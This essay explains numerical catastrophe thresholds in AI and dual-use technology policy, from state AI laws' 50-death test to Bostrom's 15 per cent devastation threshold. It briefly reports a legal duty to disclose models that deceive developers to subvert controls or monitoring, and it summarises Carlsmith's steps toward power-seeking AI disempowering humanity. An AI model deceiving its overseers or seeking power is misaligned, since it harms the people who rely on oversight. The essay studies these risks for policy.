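# Numerical Thresholds for Catastrophe in Dual-Use Technology Policy

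## What a catastrophe threshold is and what it is used for

A catastrophe threshold is a number that marks how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Philosophers use such numbers in arguments, forecasters in their questions, lawmakers in statutes and AI companies in their safety policies, and the numbers differ enormously. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a threshold for disasters catastrophic enough to justify drastic changes in how the world governs itself. They had to be at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world population, which today means about 1.2 billion people. Three US states now have laws on advanced AI with a threshold roughly 25 million times lower. Those laws define "catastrophic risk" to include a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

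California passed its law in September 2025, and AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two.

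All these thresholds concern dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The usual examples are nuclear fission, pathogen research and advanced AI. An AI model that helps scientists find new medicines might also help terrorists find new toxins. Banning a dual-use technology means losing its benefits too, so someone has to decide how much harm would justify losing those benefits. A government could ban a purely harmful technology with little need for a threshold.

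An outcome threshold is a number for how bad a result must be to count as a catastrophe, such as 15 per cent of humanity dead. It doesn't specify how likely the result is or what might cause it. A trigger is a condition that requires or permits a policy measure, such as a report, a halt or a ban. An outcome threshold can serve as a trigger, but many do not. For example, no official has a duty to act when a threshold proposed by a philosopher is crossed. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the actual concern. Training compute, the amount of computation used to build an AI model, is a proxy for danger. A death toll can also be a proxy if the underlying concern is the collapse of a working civilisation.

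A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that may fall short of ending humanity or its prospects. Authors set the threshold at different numbers, such as Bostrom's 15 per cent. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would exceed Bostrom's threshold, but it need not be existential, because more than six and a half billion people would be left to rebuild. Extinction means that everyone dies, but no number of deaths defines the permanent loss of potential, because it could happen while the population stayed the same size.

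### Outcome, risk, capability and compute thresholds

The word "threshold" has several meanings in AI policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between thresholds on risk, capability and compute. All three differ from an outcome threshold.

A risk threshold combines how bad an outcome is with how probable it is. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An outcome threshold would describe only the crash, without limiting how often such a failure may happen.

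A capability threshold is a limit on what an AI model can do, used as a proxy for the harm the model might cause. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can give working instructions for obtaining a biological weapon until it has added further safeguards. Such a model may never hurt anyone, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

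A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which lawmakers set to decide which AI models a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies can measure and forecast compute early in development, long before anyone knows what the finished model can do. However, compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability, which is itself only a rough guide to its risk.

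One statute can contain several kinds of threshold. California's law has an outcome threshold (more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which defines a "frontier model". It also requires the largest developers to write their own capability thresholds. It has no numerical risk threshold. The definition requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", so each developer has to work out what probability that implies.

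### Three jobs a number can do

Catastrophe thresholds range from 50 people to 1.2 billion, in large part because they are used for different purposes. A threshold can be used to justify a drastic measure in an argument, set the scope of a law, or trigger an action.

Bostrom uses his number in an argument about whether some future invention could make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless states acquired far greater powers of policing and global governance. Those powers are frightening in themselves, so he looks for a level of destruction bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to them, and concludes that it can be lower than extinction. He thinks even people who deeply distrust state surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The number can be fairly rough, since nobody will have to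 measure an actual event against it, but it does have to be large. With a threshold of 50 deaths the argument would fail, because a single airliner crash can kill more people than that and few people would accept worldwide surveillance to prevent one.

The 50-person threshold in the state laws mainly determines which risks the laws cover. In California, a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The document does not have to cover a foreseeable risk of 30 deaths with little damage to property. The threshold can be low because the developer's obligations are modest and do not restrict anyone's civil liberties. The developer must write a plan, follow it and publish summaries of its assessments.

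However, a number that decides which companies and models a law covers has to be clear in advance. California's law requires state officials to review these definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute and revenue meet these criteria reasonably well. A count of deaths that have not happened meets them poorly, so the 50-person test depends heavily on the developer's own judgement.

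A threshold that triggers an action must meet a stricter requirement, because someone must be able to tell that it has been met while there is still time to act. In California a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours. In both states these incidents include harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, so the 50-person definition helps determine when a report is required as well as setting scope. Some thresholds trigger much more drastic actions than a report. When a model passes a company's capability threshold, the company may have to delay its release or stop work on it.

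People sometimes take a threshold set for one purpose and use it for another, and it tends to work badly. A threshold of fifteen per cent of humanity would be useless for deciding when to file an incident report. Similarly, critics who say the 50-person test is too small to be called "catastrophic" should consider how little the test requires of anyone.

### Triggers that act on a forecast and triggers that act on harm

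A forecast trigger takes effect when someone judges that serious harm is likely enough, and an after-the-fact trigger takes effect once harm has occurred. California's law contains both kinds. Large developers must assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary by the time they release a new frontier model, while the duty to report deaths or injuries begins only after they occur.

After-the-fact triggers have the great advantage of relying on evidence. Investigators can count the dead and measure the damage, and a company's optimistic forecast does not change the result. The rule does nothing for the people already harmed, but it can help prevent the next accident. That makes sense when accidents are small enough for society to absorb and learn from, and less sense as the threshold rises. At Bostrom's level, 1.2 billion people would die before the rule applied, and the agency responsible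 for acting might no longer function. An after-the-fact trigger for human extinction is impossible because no one would be left to act on it.

The very large thresholds can only work through forecasts, but Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable. They also warn that tying a rule to such estimates may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. An estimate that is too high can also do harm by holding back a very beneficial technology.

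A thought experiment by Bostrom illustrates how awkward it can be to choose between acting on a forecast and waiting for damage. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later learned that a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. A government that acted on the forecast would have had to close university physics departments without being able to explain why publicly, and Bostrom expects that the secret would have leaked or that foreign scientists would have discovered it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, the political will to confiscate the materials would probably have existed, but the knowledge would already have spread everywhere.

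Some triggers fall between the two kinds and respond to warning signs. Under the California and New York laws, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The duty can apply even if nobody was hurt, because it depends on what the event implies about the future. Capability and compute thresholds similarly rely on measurements that can be taken today, and they are useful only to the extent that those measurements predict harm.

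### The main numbers

The table converts the main outcome thresholds into shares of today's world. For population, it uses the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026, reported in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, and 15 per cent of either figure is about 1.2 billion people. For output, it uses the $126.3 trillion that the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects for 2026 at market exchange rates. Output for the same year is $222.8 trillion when adjusted for price differences between countries, so the dollar amounts depend a good deal on the method. The percentage for the $1 billion test gives only a sense of scale, because property damage is a loss of wealth and GDP is a yearly flow of production. The 100-person row comes from an earlier version of New York's law, described in Mondaq's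 *New York's RAISE Act*, which the state has since amended.

| Outcome threshold | Source | Job | Share of today's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | California (AGORA), New York State Senate, Illinois General Assembly | Sets scope; feeds a reporting trigger | 0.0000006% of population, or 1 person in 166 million |
| Death or serious injury of at least 100 people | New York's earlier version (Mondaq) | Set scope | 0.0000012% of population, or 1 person in 83 million |
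| More than $1 billion in property damage | California (AGORA), New York State Senate, Illinois (Davis Wright Tremaine) | Sets scope; feeds a reporting trigger | 0.0008% of one year's GDP, or about four minutes of world output |
| Death of 15% of the world population | Bostrom | Justifies drastic measures | 15% of population, or 1.245 billion people |
| Fall of more than 50% in world GDP for more than a decade | Bostrom | Justifies drastic measures | 50% of GDP, or $63 trillion a year |
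| Human extinction | Bostrom, as one form of existential catastrophe | Justifies drastic measures | 100% of population, or 8.3 billion people |

For every row, we can ask whether the number tracks the loss we care about and whether anyone can tell in time that it will be crossed. Deaths and economic output are easy to state and compare, but a society can suffer losses that neither figure captures, and it can also recover within a generation from a large loss of life or output. A developer knows how much computing power it has used before it releases a model, but that figure is only indirectly related to how many deaths the model might cause. A death toll measures the loss much more directly, but it is known only after people have died.

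## Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation

Bostrom set the 15 per cent threshold as part of an argument about invention. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or a technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, and a ball cannot be returned to the urn once it is drawn.

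The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on LessWrong, identifies an early version in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords, given after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

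The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the world as it is now, and it has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake. Human motives vary widely: many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

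Bostrom counts a "destructive event" as the devastation of civilisation if it is "at least as bad as" either of two benchmarks. One is a death toll of 15 per cent of humanity, and the other is a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

### Why the bar is lower than extinction

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but the argument that this definition serves runs roughly as follows:

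1. If technology keeps advancing in the semi-anarchic default condition, some invention will make civilisational devastation extremely likely.
2. Halting technology or changing human motives would not reliably prevent this.
3. Extremely effective policing and strong global governance would, between them, prevent most of it.
4. Civilisational devastation is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to such powers.
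5. So there is a reason to create those powers, and the more probable premise 1 is, the stronger the reason.

Lowering the threshold makes premise 1 easier to believe, since more inventions could kill 15 per cent of humanity than could kill everyone, but it makes premise 4 harder to believe. Bostrom also defines a version of the hypothesis with existential catastrophe as the threshold. Hardly anyone would dispute premise 4 in that version, but premise 1 would be much harder to believe. The best threshold for his purposes is the lowest one at which premise 4 still holds.

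In support of premise 4, he compares surveillance with the occasional destruction of whole regions, as described earlier. He adds that people who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. According to a comment under *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Michael Huemer called the hypothesis "the strongest argument for a strong state" when an interviewer raised it in 2021, even though he argues that states have no real authority over their citizens.

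Neither comparison establishes the 15 per cent threshold, because the destruction of a region might kill 3 per cent of humanity or 30 per cent. The comparisons do support the claim that people would trade a lot of liberty to avoid a catastrophe short of extinction, and the argument depends only on the death of 15 per cent of humanity being bad enough to justify that trade.

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. In 2026 the total would be about $1.16 trillion, which is still below 1 per cent. He also expects that after the ruin of a few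 great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Some critics doubt that premise 2 leaves so few alternatives. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because it would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which he considers an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that bans and moratoriums may be at least as practical. They point to the 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping the space of possible technologies so that researchers can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to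 the owner but routine to a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together. However, mechanics can learn from thousands of past breakdowns, while researchers have no known black ball to learn from. Still, the panopticon would not be needed for any invention that a ban or a map could deal with.

The choice of threshold also affects which other policies look worthwhile. One reader of Bostrom's paper noted in an online discussion that a system of bunkers for rebuilding society would matter only in disasters close to extinction. The bunkers might save the species, but they would not prevent the deaths of 15 per cent of humanity. Natural disasters also become relatively more important when the threshold is devastation rather than extinction. Bostrom thinks technology is plausibly the greater danger under either threshold, but he finds the case less clear for devastation.

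### Is 15 per cent more than double the world wars and influenza?

Bostrom comes closest to defending the exact figures in a footnote. He compares the fall in GDP with the Great Depression, when world output fell by 15 per cent or less. For deaths, he writes that 15 per cent of the world population is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. He gives no death tolls, but we can test the claim with commonly cited ones.

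The First World War killed about 20 million soldiers and civilians out of roughly 1.8 billion people, or 1.1 per cent. The Second World War killed about 75 million out of 2.3 billion, or 3.3 per cent. The toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic is much less certain because many victims died in places with poor records. Estimates range from about 17 million to 100 million, and 50 million is a common middle figure.

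| Influenza deaths | Share of world population | Share killed by influenza and both wars | 15% as a multiple of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million (low) | 0.9% | 5.3% | 2.8 |
| 50 million (middle) | 2.8% | 7.2% | 2.1 |
| 100 million (high) | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.5 |

So the claim holds for the low and middle influenza estimates but fails for the high one. It stops being true at about 56 million influenza deaths, not far above the middle estimate. If the Second World War killed 85 million people, as some counts suggest, the multiple is slightly below two even with the middle influenza estimate. Bostrom is clearly right, however, that the difference is bigger in absolute terms, since fifteen per cent of today's population is over six times the combined toll even with the high estimate.

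Bostrom's argument depends little on whether the multiple is 2.1 or 1.5. It matters more that the three disasters together took 31 years and still fell short of the threshold on every estimate. Nobody alive has experienced civilisational devastation as he defines it, so people can only guess what they would give up to prevent it.

### How many easy nukes add up to devastation?

Bostrom calls a vulnerability Type 1 when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. His example is "easy nukes", an imagined nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

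If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,245 attacks to kill 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.245 billion people. Bostrom writes of hundreds of attackers who would each destroy at least one city. At a million deaths each, 300 attacks would kill 3.6 per cent of humanity, close to the share that died in the Second World War. For 300 attacks to reach 15 per cent, each would have to kill more than four million people, and there are fewer than 300 cities of that size.

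The blasts alone would therefore probably not reach the threshold. But in Bostrom's scenario, people then flee the cities, fallout makes many places uninhabitable, and the use of electricity and glass ends. In the worse version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and disease follow. Hundreds of attacks could well reach the threshold in this way, through either the later deaths or the collapse of output.

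Let *p* be the fraction of people who carry out a successful attack and *k* the number of deaths per attack. A world of *N* people then has *pN* attacks and *pNk* deaths, so the share of humanity killed is *pk*, whatever the size of the population. This is an upper limit, because some attackers would hit cities that others had already destroyed. If *k* is one million, *pk* reaches 0.15 when one person in about 6.7 million carries out a successful attack.

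Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. That means at least 8,300 people today, and only 15 per cent of them would have to succeed. If each bomb killed only 100,000 people, all 8,300 could succeed and still kill only 10 per cent of the world's population. The result is very sensitive to the size of the residual and the number of deaths per bomb, and nobody has measured either.

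Bostrom recognises a trade-off between how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. In one variant of his thought experiment, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities might survive in that world, so it might not qualify as vulnerable. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, the world would qualify, because one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.

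### First strikes, emissions and accidents

In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a version of the Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first could expect to survive relatively unharmed, so fear alone might start a war.

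The 15 per cent threshold fits this case badly. The superpowers' arsenals peaked in 1986, when the Soviet Union had about 280 million people and the United States about 240 million, in a world of nearly five billion. An American first strike that killed every Soviet citizen would have killed less than 6 per cent of humanity. Killing everyone in both countries would have brought the toll to between 10 and 11 per cent. To cross the threshold, the war would have had to spread to other countries, cause famine through its effect on the climate, or wreck the world economy for a decade. It might well have done so. But the annihilation of the Soviet Union alone would surely have been bad enough to justify a good deal of global governance, which suggests that premise 4 could work with a lower threshold.

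In Type 2b vulnerabilities, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, without any such powerful actor. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the same emissions that in reality warm the planet by about 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C. He also imagines an action that saves each person a small part of their income but ruins civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world.

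It is hard to call this a "destructive event", as the definition requires. Bostrom evidently means to add harms together. He counts hundreds of uncoordinated nuclear attacks as one devastation, and in another footnote he imagines several regimes jointly reaching the threshold by each killing part of its own population. But he gives no rule for which harms belong together or over what period. The GDP benchmark has a minimum duration, while the deaths benchmark has no time limit at all. About 60 million people die every year from all causes, so a number equal to 15 per cent of today's population dies roughly every 20 years. Tobacco, which kills about 7 million people a year, would need nearly 180 years to reach the same total. Nobody would call smoking civilisational devastation, but the definition needs a time limit to exclude it. (The US state laws on AI handle the problem by counting only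 the harm from a single incident.)

Type 0 vulnerabilities are accidents in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its users devastate civilisation without meaning to. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Everyone dies, so this counts as devastation wherever the threshold is set. Avoiding such accidents depends on correct safety calculations, and scientists sometimes get their calculations wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Global governance can do only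 a limited amount to prevent a pure Type 0 accident, because by definition even perfectly coordinated actors would have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### The words "at least as bad as"

Read strictly, the definition can include events that kill less than 15 per cent of the world's population. An event qualifies if it is at least as bad as either benchmark, so the threshold is whichever benchmark is less bad. Suppose someone thinks that halving world output for a decade would be as bad as 500 million deaths. They would count a war that killed 600 million people, about 7 per cent of humanity, as civilisational devastation. Someone who considers the loss of output worse than 1.2 billion deaths would not, and Bostrom doesn't say how many deaths would be as bad as that loss.

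Mixed cases raise the same problem. A pandemic that killed 8 per cent of people and reduced output by 30 per cent for 15 years would meet neither benchmark, but it could easily be as bad as one of them. The clause also covers harms other than death and lost output, such as mass enslavement or permanent tyranny, provided they count as "destructive events".

Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint about definitions of existential risk that refer to lost "potential" or "value". Whether a risk meets such a definition depends on the analyst's moral assumptions, so two careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions. Bostrom's benchmarks are much more concrete, and their remaining looseness does little harm in a philosophical argument, because readers can apply their own values and see whether premise 4 still seems true. The same looseness would be a much bigger problem for an agency that had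 to classify actual events.

### Objections and replies

The published criticism is mostly about surveillance rather than the number itself. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that the hypothesis shows how an uncritical embrace of security thinking can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance". They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but a risk may never go away.

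Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that people do in trying to prevent a catastrophe. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had higher death tolls, even after the researchers controlled for severity. They also report little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. These findings suggest that governments handle emergency powers badly, but they do not show that Bostrom's panopticon would fail, because they concern far smaller dangers and far weaker surveillance than he describes.

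Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If a surveillance state stopped 90 per cent of attackers but made would-be attackers ten times as common, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. Ćirković does not measure the effect, and his main illustration is fictional, so its size is unknown.

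Bostrom acknowledges in his paper that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He claims only to have found one reason in favour of stronger powers, and explicitly declines to judge whether they would be desirable overall. At the TED conference he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", as Futurism reported. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd he said that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow might, if bad enough, count as an existential catastrophe, but that many collapses of civilisation would not, because a new civilisation might rise hundreds or thousands of years later.

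These statements make it hard to accuse him of overlooking the danger, but they complicate premise 4. By his own standards, the proposed surveillance could do more harm than the devastation it is meant to prevent. Anyone deciding whether to build the panopticon would have to compare the chance of losing 15 per cent of humanity with the chance of a permanent tyranny, and the threshold describes only the first. A reader can take the hypothesis seriously and still reject the remedy. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed the drawbacks and benefits and concluded that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea at present.

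Another objection is that the threshold does not account for probability. Cremer and Kemp ask how probable an outcome must be before it counts as a legitimate existential risk, and the same question applies to civilisational devastation. Bostrom's definition does not specify a probability, but his hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely. He also writes that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

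A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites that passage in Bostrom's defence. The commenter adds that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only where a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. The point about proportionality is fair, but the second claim goes too far, because the summary of Bostrom's paper also calls for worldwide surveillance against inventions that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions.

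His reply on probability also leaves out timing. Under the hypothesis, the dangerous capability will arrive "at some point", which could mean next year or in five centuries. A distant danger is a weak reason to accept surveillance now. Bostrom answers that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be only hours or days. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits this might make oppression more likely.

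Finally, Cremer and Kemp call the line between existential and lesser global catastrophes hazy and arbitrary, and the 15 per cent threshold is open to the same criticism. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's older existential threshold is so high that past genocides and other mass violence count as endurable. The 15 per cent threshold only partly answers this objection, since both world wars still fall well below it.

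Another part of Bostrom's paper contains a better defence of the 15 per cent threshold than the footnote about the wars, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. He suggests treating each order of magnitude of destructive power as about equally likely. A new technology that let an average person kill at least a million people might be roughly as likely to stop at one million as at ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is then just as uncertain. Doubling the threshold to 30 per cent doubles that number, which is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers between three and six orders of magnitude, the change would affect only 5 to 10 per cent of possible Type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only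 5 or 10 per cent.

The choice between a threshold of 15 per cent and one of 30 therefore hardly matters for inventions like easy nukes. The choice of threshold matters much more for wars between states, where the number of possible victims is easier to estimate. Counting only direct deaths, the annihilation of the Soviet Union in 1986 would have met a threshold of 5 per cent but not one of 15.

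## Other numerical definitions of global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risks lack "a single crisp definition", according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review. Besides Bostrom's 15 per cent, some authors set the threshold at 10 million deaths, about 0.12 per cent of today's population, and others at a quarter of humanity, roughly 200 times as many people. The definition in US law does not include a number.

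### How an example became a definition

Bostrom used a much lower figure eleven years before his paper on the vulnerable world. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count. One that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, would count even if it spared some region of the world. They leave the range in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Both examples pair one death with $1 million of damage. They don't defend this rate, which probably just results from choosing round numbers.

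Others soon treated the upper example as a boundary. Baum (2009) reported in a review of the book that the editors define global catastrophes as events causing "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more". A later paper submitted to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction omitted "roughly". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, adopted this threshold as one of several measures. Apparently, no one had added a reason for it in the 16 years between the book and the RAND study.

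Willis and colleagues found problems with this definition. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both would qualify every year if ongoing causes of death counted. They infer that the definition must refer to new and sudden events, which seems to exclude gradual harm, such as much of the harm from climate change. The definition also leaves out damage to governments and to quality of life.

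The threshold is low enough that many historical events meet it. Bostrom and Ćirković's examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of the Great Leap Forward and both world wars. COVID-19 would qualify too, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Most people would call these events catastrophes, but several of them happened in the twentieth century alone, so a forecast of at least one more by 2100 would be close to certain and would provide little information about new technology.

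A threshold fixed in dollars also falls relative to world output with inflation and economic growth. In 2008, $10 trillion was about 16 per cent of annual world output, and it is now about 8 per cent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a dollar figure for a different purpose. His 2021 report on power-seeking AI divides the danger into six steps and multiplies their probabilities:

1. It becomes possible by 2070 to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65 per cent).
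2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do (40 per cent).
4. Some systems seek power and do great harm, "say" more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

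The first four steps multiply to about 14 per cent and all six to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The $1 trillion marker, less than 1 per cent of a year's world output, is meant only to separate serious failures from minor ones, and by writing "say" he signals that he isn't attached to the exact amount. Still, someone who quoted the 14 per cent as his estimate of existential catastrophe would nearly triple his original 5 per cent.

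### A tenth or a quarter of humanity

Other definitions use a share of the population, which doesn't drift in the same way. The definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as Gizmodo quoted it, covers events or processes that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) uses almost the same threshold, the death of 10 per cent of humanity "or severe damage on a similar scale". Farquhar worked on both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it would be if they were independent.

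The main support for a tenth comes from history. Rhodes and colleagues describe such an event as one the present generation has never experienced directly. According to a HuffPost article published the day the Cotton-Barratt report came out, the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in 20, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer one in six. A tenth falls between these figures, so it excludes everything in living memory and includes the worst medieval plague. But any figure from 6 to 16 per cent, including Bostrom's 15, would do the same.

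*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing 10 per cent or more of the world's population, and "global catastrophic risk" as the probability of losing 25 per cent. Both definitions also require "the severe disruption of global critical systems", such as food, and both allow a period of years or decades. The 10 per cent threshold is meant to mark a loss that has a precedent, and the 25 per cent threshold an unprecedented one. The paper calls the thresholds "partly arbitrary" and offers them as general heuristics that leave out illness and cultural and economic loss.

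The condition about critical systems makes the definitions stricter because it must be met in addition to the death toll. It probably rules out very little at the level of a quarter of humanity, since it is hard to imagine that many people dying while food, trade and energy carried on much as before. Requiring either condition instead of both would have changed the definitions far more, because they would then have covered a collapse with a lower death toll, such as a collapse of the world food system that killed 5 per cent of people, which meets neither threshold as written.

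Kemp and colleagues defend their threshold for "extreme" warming, 3°C or more by 2100, much more fully. They argue that such warming is well beyond international targets, that the risks climate scientists track become high or very high between 2 and 3°C, that self-amplifying changes become substantially more likely, and that the impacts become far more uncertain. Nobody has found a similar change in the evidence at 10 or 25 per cent of the population.

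### Definitions made for forecasting

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. So that everyone would apply the same definitions, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

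The five-year window makes the question easier to settle, because someone can compare population figures at two dates, but it also makes the definition much stricter. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. By its figures, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20 per cent of the world's population, but over a few decades. A 10 per cent loss therefore has precedents under Kemp and colleagues' definition but may have none within the tournament's five-year window.

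The table applies each definition to three pandemics. The second column converts the percentages using today's population, but the results for each pandemic use the population at the time.

| Definition | Deaths needed today | Time limit | COVID-19 | 1918 influenza | Black Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper example | 10 million | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, deaths only | About 830 million | None | No | No | Yes |
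| Kemp and colleagues, decimation | 830 million, plus disrupted systems | Years or decades | No | No | Probably |
| Karger and colleagues, catastrophe | Over 830 million | Five years | No | No | Doubtful |
| Kemp and colleagues, catastrophe | 2.1 billion, plus disrupted systems | Years or decades | No | No | No |

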